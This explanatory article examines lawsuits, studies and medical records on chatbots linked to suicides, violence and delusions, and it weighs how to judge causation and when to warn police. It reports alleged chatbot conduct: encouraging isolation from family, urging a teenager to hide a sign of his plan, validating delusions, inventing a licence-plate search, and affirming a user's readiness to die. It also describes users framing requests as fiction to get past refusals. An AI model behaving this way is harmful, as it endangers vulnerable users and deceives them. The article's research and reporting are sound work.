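Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and their conversations were often romantic and sometimes sexual. Character.AI displayed a notice above every chat that the characters' words were made up. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that he knew he was not talking to a real person. He still wrote in his journal that he was in love with her.

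His mother, Megan Garcia, says he withdrew from other people, left his basketball team and did worse at school. His parents, who did not know about the relationship, sent him to a therapist, but he preferred to discuss his problems with the character.

In one exchange published by the Times, Setzer told the character that he thought about suicide. It told him not to talk that way and said it would die if it lost him. The reply discouraged suicide, but it stayed within the romance and did not direct him to anyone else. Garcia's lawsuit alleges that in another exchange the character asked whether he had a plan, and treated his doubts about it as no reason to stop. Setzer died in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange in which the character was still playing his lover and did not acknowledge that he was in danger.

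Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directs people to a suicide prevention line when they use certain phrases. The app did not have this pop-up when Setzer died. The company also said Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit, which the app allowed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

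### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By the end of November he was telling it that he felt numb and saw no meaning in life. In January 2025 he began asking about ways to end his life, and his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information. He died that April. IBTimes UK reports that his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025.

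ChatGPT repeatedly advised him to tell someone how he felt or call a crisis line. But he learned to get around its refusals by saying his questions were for a story, an idea that ChatGPT had given him, according to the Times. The lawsuit claims that ChatGPT also helped him write a suicide note and kept him from turning to family and friends (Fortune's summary of the complaint). When he said he felt close to his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother knew only the side of him that he chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything.

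Perhaps the most serious allegation is that when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where his family would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. Even if he was suicidal for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, this reply may have removed a chance for someone to step in.

In November 2025, OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had told it that people he turned to had ignored him. It also said he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him.

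### Christian Madison

Christian Madison, a 29-year-old accountant and mother in Alabama, began using ChatGPT in December 2024 for everyday tasks such as emails and expenses, according to Futurism's Dupré (2026). She later talked to it about her personal troubles and her faith. She grew attached to the chatbot, which took the name "Virehn", according to Slovenske novice's *Pretresljiva smrt 29-letnice*, a Slovenian report based on the Daily Mail's coverage.

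Her family alleges that GPT-4o convinced her it was "her friend, her love and eventually her God", IBTimes UK reports. They say it isolated her, wrote religious texts about sacrifice and told her she was a prophet. It allegedly assured her that she was not delusional when the question came up. The lawsuit claims that it came to present her death as a necessary part of her mission.

Madison had been in hospital after an earlier suicide attempt. Her family says the chatbot still treated her experiences as part of her mission and did not direct her to professional help. On 9 June 2025, the day she died, she allegedly asked it whether she was ready, and it said yes.

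The family filed its lawsuit a year later. OpenAI did not respond to Dupré, but Slovenske novice reports that the company expressed sympathy, said ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or psychological care, and said it keeps improving its safeguards.

In two more recent lawsuits, the families also say that their relatives first used ChatGPT for practical purposes and later confided in it. The mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado who died in autumn 2025, alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant and then romanticised death. OpenAI told CBS News that it was reviewing the filings in a "very tragic situation". The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT led him from questions about Stoic philosophy to the belief that life was not worth living, and that nobody alerted them when he asked it about suicide 23 days before his death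 (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)).

### What the cases have in common

Setzer, Raine and Madison all told a chatbot things they kept from some or all of the people close to them. If someone tells a friend that they are thinking about suicide, the friend can stay with them, call their parents or take them to a doctor. A chatbot can only recommend these steps. Confiding in it may bring enough relief that the person puts off telling anyone else, and then nobody who could help knows they are in danger.

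A chatbot can also directly discourage people from confiding in others, as the Raines and Madison's family allege. This can probably happen even if the chatbot wasn't designed to isolate people. If a person writes that his family would never understand, a sycophantic chatbot tends to agree. Even if the reply is meant to comfort him, it confirms his reason for keeping quiet.

The chatbots also went along with stories in which talk of death meant something else. The character Setzer talked to answered as a fictional lover would, Raine said he was writing fiction, and Madison allegedly believed she was fulfilling a prophecy. The father of Jonathan Gavalas makes a similar allegation against Google's Gemini, in a case that also involved a planned attack. An LLM continues the kind of text it receives, so words that would be alarming in an ordinary message can be treated as part of the plot.

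Developers can't solve this by banning the subject, because novelists write about suicide and grieving people need to discuss it. The chatbot has to recognise when someone writing a story is in danger. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, tested dozens of models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users. Axios (2026) reports that leading models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly. But most still helped too readily with suicide-related fiction and farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent, sometimes in the same reply that recommended support.

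### Why long conversations are riskier

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaks its rules.

OpenAI did not explain why this happens. One likely reason is that every reply continues the whole transcript. If a new conversation opens with a statement of suicidal intent, that statement is nearly all the model has to respond to. After three months, it may be one line among thousands, many of them replies in which the chatbot stayed in character or went along with the user. Or it may have dropped out of the context window, or been made in a separate chat that the model can't access.

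The problem may have shrunk. In October 2025, OpenAI said that its updated model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then claimed that further changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rate of 95% can't rise by half, so the second test was presumably harder. The company didn't publish the starting rate, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

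An independent simulation study described by IBTimes UK found that GPT-5.2 responded much more safely to a delusional user than GPT-4o had, even as the conversation grew longer. Long conversations therefore don't necessarily weaken a model's safeguards.

### Tests of replies to suicide questions

The best-known test, by the American research institute RAND, appeared in the journal *Psychiatric Services* on the day the Raines filed their lawsuit. McBain and colleagues had 13 clinical experts sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, based on how much a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies.

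A chatbot should tell someone how many people die by suicide each year, but it should not give instructions to someone who asks for help with an attempt. The 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions directly, and that all three chatbots tested declined the highest-risk ones. Their responses to questions between those levels were inconsistent. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of questions at the second-highest level of risk (404 Media), yet the chatbots often hesitated to answer people looking for therapeutic help.

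The study used models from 2024 and single questions, so it could not detect the loss of safeguards over time. In another test from 2025, *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, models rated 48 possible replies to suicidal people. The models ranked the replies much as experts did but scored them more leniently. GPT-4o scored 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did.

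*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated RAND's questions with newer models. GPT-5 answered the second-highest-risk questions directly 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%, while DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. There are only five questions at that level, so one of them can change a model's score by 20 percentage points. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which sells a mental health chatbot called Ash. Ash never answered the second-highest-risk questions directly either, but it also gave direct answers to only 5% of the lowest-risk questions, which are harmless requests for information.

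A 2026 successor, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. Each began with the user disclosing suicidal thoughts. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. The user kept declining for as long as the chatbot kept recommending help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

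Every conversation included a recommendation to seek help, and 99.7% included it in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped recommending it sooner.

A model could keep recommending help and still respond poorly in other ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The Claude models rarely repeated their recommendation but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Only 2% of replies that urged outside help included a question about what was stopping the user from getting it. The answer might be that she couldn't afford a therapist or feared going to hospital.

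Chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This resembles what the families describe but is much milder. The scripted user had no age or history and never explained a refusal. The researchers also tested the models without the extra instructions and filters that consumer apps may have.

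Chatbots still struggle to respond to indirect signs of danger. If a teenager gives away his guitar and says he won't need it any more, a parent would probably be alarmed, even though he hasn't mentioned suicide. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated chatbot conversations with adolescents. Telling the chatbots to take account of a teenager's needs reduced failures across all the safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%, but they still failed to respond to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time.

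### What a complaint can show about cause

Lawyers writing a complaint choose the excerpts that best support their case, and a few sentences from thousands of messages may leave out the chatbot's attempts to help and the rest of the person's life. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says initial filings often omit many of the factors in such cases. That is a fair warning, but OpenAI is the defendant and also chooses what to emphasise.

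Simple counts can be misleading, as in the Raine case. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. Both can be true, because a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The content and order of the other messages matter more than these counts, but OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal.

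Suicide usually has several causes, including mental illness, loss, conflict and access to means, and they are hard to separate. Madison's earlier attempt, for example, may have resulted from delusions that the chatbot strengthened, or an illness may have caused both the attempt and the delusions. LBCI reports, citing Habib's family, that he had no history of mental illness and that police identified his conversations with AI as a contributing factor.

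Some people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot shortly beforehand by coincidence. About a quarter of American adults now use chatbots every day, and more than 48,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2024. If people who die by suicide used chatbots at the same rate, about 12,000 daily users would die by suicide in such a year even if chatbots had no effect. Recent chatbot conversations on someone's phone are therefore weak evidence of harm. A chatbot message that discourages the person from seeking help is much stronger evidence, but it still can't prove that they would otherwise have lived.

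A chatbot could also contribute to a person's death without having made them suicidal, by providing information, strengthening their decision or talking them out of telling their family. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. If so, ChatGPT may not have started his crisis, but it could still have made rescue less likely, as alleged.

### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

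Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika and published the results in 2024. Thirty of them, the 3% mentioned earlier, said without being asked about it specifically that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. A kind reply in the middle of the night could plausibly help someone get through a crisis that would have passed by morning.

The survey can't show how many of the 30 would have attempted suicide without the app, because it had no comparison group. It also can't include anyone who died. Lawsuits have the opposite bias, since families don't sue when a chatbot helps. Comparing the number of lawsuits with the number of grateful users therefore can't show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

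It can even be hard to tell whether a single conversation went well. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash and found three about self-harm in which the chatbot had failed to provide crisis resources. In one, the user wrote afterwards that they had wanted to hurt themselves that morning, but after talking to the chatbot "the urge went away". The researchers still counted the conversation as a failure because it lacked crisis resources, although the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later.

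## What happened in the cases that ended in violence against others?

Chatbots have played two different roles in violent cases. In some, a chatbot confirmed a belief that made violence seem necessary, such as that a relative was an enemy agent. In others, a person who already meant to hurt people asked a chatbot for information or approval. The spell clearly includes beliefs that grew in conversation. But someone who seeks help with an attack he has already decided on may be no more absorbed in the chatbot than he would be in a search engine.

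### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning in 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, and the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence before sentencing him. The judge's findings in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) are therefore much firmer evidence than the claims in a lawsuit.

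Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He joined the companion app Replika on 2 December, after buying the crossbow, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea. He called his companion Sarai and told it things he was hiding from his family. When he said he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he named the Queen as his target, it called this "very wise", according to Vice's *Man Who Tried to Kill Queen With Crossbow Encouraged by AI Chatbot*. It also said no when he asked whether it thought he was mad or delusional.

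When Chail said he would probably die, Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. Two months after his arrest, he told police that he had remembered this reply while hiding in the grounds and had given himself up because of it. Hilliard accepted that account. The same companion seems to have both encouraged the attack and helped to stop it, perhaps because a devoted partner in a story might say either thing.

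The psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic. Dr Brown, who treated him in hospital, thought he was psychotic and that his loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought that Chail was not psychotic and that he knew he was talking to an AI, but also that the chatbot's support might have strengthened Chail's intentions.

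Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. This delusion may have developed from imaginary figures he had known since childhood. But Hilliard found that Chail had formed the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

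In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut, according to police statements reported by Fortune (2025). The Independent reports that he had a history of mental health struggles. He called ChatGPT "Bobby" and posted his conversations with it online, where Wall Street Journal reporters found them, according to the Online News Association's *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*.

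Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT "validated and magnified each new paranoid belief" and portrayed the people closest to Soelberg, especially his mother, as enemies (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Sued After Family Claims ChatGPT 'Enabled' Murder-Suicide in US Case*). OpenAI had responded to the suits filed a month earlier, including Brooks's, by saying it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*).

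Paranoid delusions often involve the people someone lives with, so Soelberg might have come to fear his mother without a chatbot. But if the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT's claims about her were based only on his descriptions, while a friend who had met her could have told him that she was not a spy.

### Jonathan Gavalas

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, started using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans, Mint reports. He helped run his father's business and had no documented history of mental illness. He was estranged from his wife and began confiding in Gemini about the marriage. He soon named it Xia, and it began calling him its husband, according to To Vima's *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself*, a Wall Street Journal report that draws on the chat transcripts.

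His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. He alleges that Gemini told Jonathan it needed a robotic body and sent him to a storage facility near Miami's airport to intercept a humanoid robot. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) also reports the allegation that Gemini encouraged him to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would leave no witnesses. Jonathan went to the facility armed with knives, but the truck supposedly carrying the robot never came. On 1 October, Gemini allegedly sent him back for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code, but the code didn't work.

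According to the suit, Gemini then presented his death as the only way for them to be together. He died by suicide on 2 October.

The Miami Herald reports that the companies and places Gemini named were real. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who also represents Adams's estate, argues that this made the story more believable, since a missing building might have alerted Gavalas to the fantasy. The address was the one part of the story he could easily check, but the fact that it existed was no evidence that a robot was on its way there.

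Google says Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. A spokesperson described the exchanges as fantasy role-playing, according to Wallman in *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide*. The transcripts partly support this defence. Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model playing a role, and sometimes tried to end the conversation.

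But the role-play resumed after these reminders, and Gavalas told Gemini that he had gone to the storage facility with knives. By then he was clearly doing more than playing a game. Sarai had similarly told Chail that it was "a robot through and through", but the next day it said that its love was real. A reminder probably does little good if the chatbot then returns to the story.

### How an ordinary car becomes evidence

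Gavalas once sent Gemini a picture of a number plate. According to the complaint, Gemini replied, "Plate received. Running it now", then said that the car belonged to a federal task force that was watching him and had followed him home.

This reply, like ChatGPT's claim to have flagged Brooks's conversation to OpenAI, only had to fit the story so far, which already included federal agents and a failed mission. But to Gavalas, it would have looked like the result of a search.

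Suppose a man thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that a parked car is being used to watch him. He asks a chatbot to check, believing that it would always identify a surveillance car and would wrongly flag an innocent one only once in 10,000 times. If those error rates were right and the chatbot said yes, he should be about 91% sure that he is being watched. But if the chatbot would have said yes about any car, the chance is still one in 1,000.

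Once he is convinced, he has a reason to look at every other car in the street, and with each one he has something new to ask about. Evidence against the story can also support it. When the door code failed, Gavalas had good reason to doubt everything Gemini had told him about the building. But Gemini allegedly told him that the mission had been compromised, which made the failure look like the work of his enemies.

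A persecutory belief can also discredit the people who might correct it. Allan Brooks's belief in his mathematical discovery at least led him to contact experts. But Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, so any reassurance from his father could have seemed like part of the plot. Someone who believes the people around him are dangerous may also see violence as self-defence. But most people with persecutory delusions never attack anyone, so the belief alone doesn't explain why a few do.

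### People who had already decided on violence

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations with Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting. According to Hindustan Times, her suit claims that ChatGPT told him what would bring a shooting more national attention, and that it either "failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges more broadly that OpenAI's carelessness helped mass shooters.

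A journalism student could ask about news coverage of shootings, so a chatbot can recognise the danger only by considering the question together with the person's other messages. If the suit is right, ChatGPT failed to do this. That would be a serious failure, but a different one from persuading someone that he has enemies or giving him a reason to kill. Even the claim that a chatbot helped with a plan can be hard to prove. A North Carolina man, for example, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the charges against her for insufficient evidence.

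On 10 February 2026, in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local school, before apparently taking her own life (Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*). OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations in June 2025 because they described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa. OpenAI banned the account.

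Staff considered telling the police but decided against it, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports. OpenAI said that the activity didn't meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others" (The Standard). About a dozen employees had reviewed it, and some wanted to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. (Edelson is the law firm representing the Adams and Gavalas families.)

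OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting. It also revealed that Van Rootselaar had a second account. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* reports that an OpenAI representative said the company would refer the first account to police if it were discovered today. The flagged messages suggest that she was thinking about violence eight months before the attack, but they don't show whether ChatGPT encouraged her or changed what she believed.

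### When should a company warn the police?

The case for warning the police is strongest when nobody else knows about the danger. Chail wrote that he had been lying to nearly everyone except Sarai. He named his target to the chatbot eight days before he entered the castle grounds, so a report from the company could have given the police a week's notice. But he also called himself a Sith, a *Star Wars* villain, on an app that offered role-play, so a reviewer might easily have taken the whole conversation for a game.

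Violent words alone are a poor reason to call the police. A threat is more credible when it names a real person or place, gives a date, or mentions preparations already made. Gavalas, for example, told Gemini that he had already gone armed to the storage facility. A chatbot's replies are an unreliable guide to the danger, because chatbots sometimes encouraged violent thoughts in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied.

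A company with very many users will produce many false alarms even if its system is accurate. Suppose 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack, and an automated system flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag 108 attackers and about 120,000 other people, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct. If human reviewers then dismissed 99% of the false alarms but also missed a tenth of the flagged attackers, the company would report about 97 attackers and 1,200 innocent people. These numbers are invented, but an imbalance of this kind is unavoidable when attackers are very rare.

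Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm on each side. A warning is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the threat is real, H is the harm that a warning would be expected to prevent, and F is the harm done by reporting an innocent person. If H is 100 times as large as F, a company should warn the police whenever p is above about 1%. In the example, that would rule out sending every automated flag to the police, but it would justify reporting the cases that remained after human review, about 7% of which would be real.

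F is easy to underestimate. Having to explain a murder scene to detectives might be unpleasant for a novelist but not disastrous. An armed visit to someone who is frightened and confused could end in a death. If that person already thinks the government is watching them, the visit would also seem to prove them right. Other users might stop mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot once they knew it could report them, including people who would never act on those thoughts and badly need to talk about them. And 1,200 mistaken reports would take police officers away from real threats.

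H also depends on what the police can do. They may be unable to act on a vague fantasy, or may not know where an anonymous user lives. In Tumbler Ridge, about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so nobody can be sure that a report in June would have prevented it. But banning the account did not warn anyone outside the company, and Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through other accounts.

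## Do chatbots cause these breakdowns, and how common are they?

There is reasonable evidence that chatbots can reinforce delusions, but nobody has shown how often they cause a breakdown in a person who would otherwise have stayed well. Doctors have described a few patients in detail, and researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have searched medical records for more cases. Neither the case reports nor the records can show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot, so they can't establish that chatbots caused the breakdowns.

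### Four explanations

Suppose a student spends most nights for a month talking to a chatbot, and doctors then admit her to hospital because she believes it has chosen her to prevent a war. The chatbot may have triggered an illness in someone who was healthy, or worsened one she already had. She may have been about to fall ill anyway, and the chatbot only influenced what her delusion was about. Or she may already have been ill, and turned to the chatbot because the illness kept her awake and filled her with ideas her friends were tired of hearing.

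| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot triggers illness in a healthy person | Heavy use begins before any symptoms, and similar people who don't use chatbots fall ill less often |
| It worsens an existing illness | Patients who use chatbots relapse more often or stay ill longer, and improve when they stop |
| It gives its content to an illness that would have come anyway | Delusions about AI become more common, but the total number of people falling ill does not rise |
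| The person uses it more because they are already ill | Symptoms appear before the increase in use, and cutting back makes little difference to the illness |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an unrecognised illness may lead someone to use a chatbot intensively, and that this use then makes the illness worse. A chatbot might also bring on an illness a year earlier than it would otherwise have started.

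Psychosis often begins in adolescence or early adulthood, when people also use generative AI most. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* adds that people at higher risk of psychosis seem more likely to use digital media in problematic ways. We should therefore expect many patients with new psychosis to have long chat histories even if chatbots never caused psychosis.

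People have long had delusions about machines, which is consistent with the idea that a chatbot supplies only the content of a delusion. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes a recent group of patients, some of whom thought that social media platforms or smartphones were reading their thoughts. The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor told Scientific American that AI can start a downward spiral but "does not make the biological conditions" that leave someone prone to delusions.

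### From a warning to case reports

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He thought it could be disorienting to talk to a machine that seems alive, particularly if it agrees with far-fetched ideas. There were no verified cases at the time, so he invented examples, such as a person who believes he has devised a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet (PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*). Two years later, Allan Brooks developed a similar belief, that his mathematics would change the world. This makes Østergaard's idea more credible, but grandiose delusions are common, and some were bound to involve chatbots once hundreds of millions of people were using them.

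*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first detailed accounts by doctors of such a breakdown. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work and had never had psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

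ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother. But during a second sleepless night it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was "at the edge of something". Within hours she was in hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medicine, and she went home after seven days.

Her delusions returned three months later. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had again slept little, this time because of air travel. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but the replies from the newer model, GPT-5, did little to reinforce her delusions. Pierre and colleagues accept that this relapse suggests the chatbot's role may have been coincidental, but they still conclude from the first set of logs that the chatbot helped the delusion form. Amandeep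 Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which drugs are a likelier cause than the chatbot. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total, and he talked at length to GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. When he asked it what mania was, the reply was, "You're not broken. You're expanding".

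The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed, and he cited the chatbot's advice when he refused it. So even if the drugs caused his mania, the chatbot may have delayed his treatment. Shah and Morrin consider it speculative that the chatbot contributed to the illness itself.

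*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient in these reports, a 13-year-old girl. Her parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. She had a fast pulse and a slight fever, believed she had special powers, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

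Extensive physical tests found no underlying disease, though Aquilina still thinks the girl probably had a viral infection. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and mood disorders ran in her family. She recovered over three weeks of treatment but became depressed about two months after the hospital visit, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. That diagnosis makes it more likely that she would have become ill at some point anyway, but it doesn't rule out the chatbot as a reason she became ill at 13.

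A Danish man in his twenties is the most likely case of a chatbot triggering mental illness in a healthy person. He took no drugs, had no personal or family history of mental illness, and slept about eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch. While finishing his master's thesis, he gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Within weeks he believed that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT supported these beliefs throughout, even while he was in hospital.

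The doctors treating him paid little attention to the chatbot. He understood its importance about six months later, when he read a newspaper article about AI and delusions. His psychiatrist then read the whole chat log and agreed with him that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. He was well seven months after leaving hospital, although he had never taken the antipsychotic he was prescribed. But he had also been under great strain, with serious illness in his family, and a first manic episode at his age can be the start of bipolar disorder, which seven months is too short to rule out.

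### Risk factors

Sleep loss, drugs or stimulants, earlier mental health problems, and isolation recur in these reports. The girl, for example, was lonely and had been bullied, and she called the chatbot "a replacement friend". *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) applies the stress-vulnerability model to chatbots. In this model, psychosis begins when stress exceeds what a vulnerable person can cope with. Someone with a strong family history of psychosis might therefore fall ill under much less stress than another person could withstand.

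A chatbot can contribute to a breakdown through another risk factor, such as lost sleep. The girl said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. If those conversations kept her awake, and the lost sleep helped to bring on mania, then the chatbot contributed. If mania was already keeping her awake, she may only have used the chatbot to fill the time. Knowing whether the mania or the sleep loss came first would help to distinguish these possibilities, but mania can begin so gradually that even the patient can't say when it started.

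Risk factors identified from a few cases are also provisional. Doctors write up patients who strike them as unusual, and they may search a sick person's history for causes more thoroughly than a healthy person's. Many people sleep badly, live alone and talk to chatbots without becoming psychotic.

### What medical records show

Searching the records of a whole health service avoids some of this selection. Olsen and colleagues, in Østergaard's group, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The notes ran from September 2022 to June 2025. Of the 126 patients whose notes contained a match, 38 had used a chatbot in a way that may have harmed them. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. Less attention has gone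 to the 32 patients whose notes described uses that seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or feeling less lonely.

Nobody had systematically asked these patients about chatbots, so the 38 are only the cases that staff happened to write down. Østergaard calls them "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Such entries became more frequent over the period, but he thinks part of the rise reflects growing awareness among staff. The team also says the notes don't prove chatbots caused the harm.

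*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is a newer American study that focuses on psychosis. It uses records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. Among 215,712 people who had received mental health care, the researchers found 28 with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. That is 0.013%, or about one patient in 7,700.

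The researchers sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the object of a delusion in six, and triggered new symptoms in three previously healthy people. One case fit no category.

Yet 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. This is consistent with the count of three, because people can have another mental illness before their first episode of psychosis. Of the 28 patients, 24 had received outpatient treatment before and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. In a comparison group of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly, for example to find recipes, only three were in a first episode.

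Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, since a new delusion may be less settled than one a patient has held for ten years. But doctors also ask more about recent events when someone first becomes psychotic, so they may have recorded chatbot use more carefully in those patients. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's sycophancy may partly explain this, although far more people were using chatbots by then.

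### What the companies' figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives much larger numbers. It estimates the percentage of users who show certain signs in a given week. The last column below applies those percentages to the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
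|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

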